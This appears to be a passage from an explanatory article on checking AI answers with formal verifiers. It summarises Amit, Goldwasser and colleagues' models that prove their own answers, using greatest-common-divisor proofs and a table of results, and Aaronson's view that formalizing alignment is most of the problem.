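At the other extreme, some questions can be stated completely in formal terms. An ordinary program can then serve as the verifier, which removes the difficulties with oracles. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to give an answer and then prove to such a program that it is correct.

A model that is right on 90% of test questions might still be wrong on the one a user cares about. Amit and colleagues therefore rely on a hand-written verifier that rejects every wrong answer with high probability, whatever the question and whichever model produced the answer. The model can still fail to prove a right answer. They measure how often it produces an answer that the verifier accepts, and call this its verifiability.

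In their experiment, a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. Its proof consists of two integers, one to multiply each number, chosen so that the products add up to the divisor. For 30 and 42, the divisor is 6, and the integers 3 and −2 are a proof because 3·30 − 2·42 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both numbers. It never accepts a wrong answer, because any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide the left side of the equation, and so can't be larger than the right side.

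| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After training on answers with proofs, the model could prove only about three-fifths of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when the verifier accepted, raised this share but took four million training steps. Showing the model the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the two integers, worked better and took only 100,000 training steps. The model also learned to prove answers that need more steps of the algorithm than its training examples showed.

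The proofs in this experiment are single messages, so the verifier needs neither random numbers nor polynomials. The definition also covers longer conversations and applies to any problem with an interactive proof, including every problem in PSPACE. Models that write proofs for Lean also fit the definition, with Lean's proof checker as the verifier. The main limitation of Amit and colleagues' training methods is that they require a separate model for each kind of problem. Someone must also write a sound verifier for each kind.

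### Formalizing what the verifier wants to know

Many questions about the safety of an AI system have not been stated as exactly as the definition of a greatest common divisor. Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025) that OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022 with this problem in mind. The team wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could help a weak but trustworthy verifier get the truth from a powerful AI.

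Aaronson objects that these theorems all require the claim to be stated mathematically. He asks how anyone would formalize "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suggests that doing so may be "like, 90% of the problem". He still hopes that the theory will lead to something useful.

Using human judgment as an oracle reduces how much has to be formalized. For example, the instructions for reviewing a contract can have a person decide whether a clause is fair, without defining fairness. But someone must still write instructions that lead from such judgments to the right conclusion. For a claim about how an AI system will behave in untested situations, it is unclear what to ask people or how to combine their answers.
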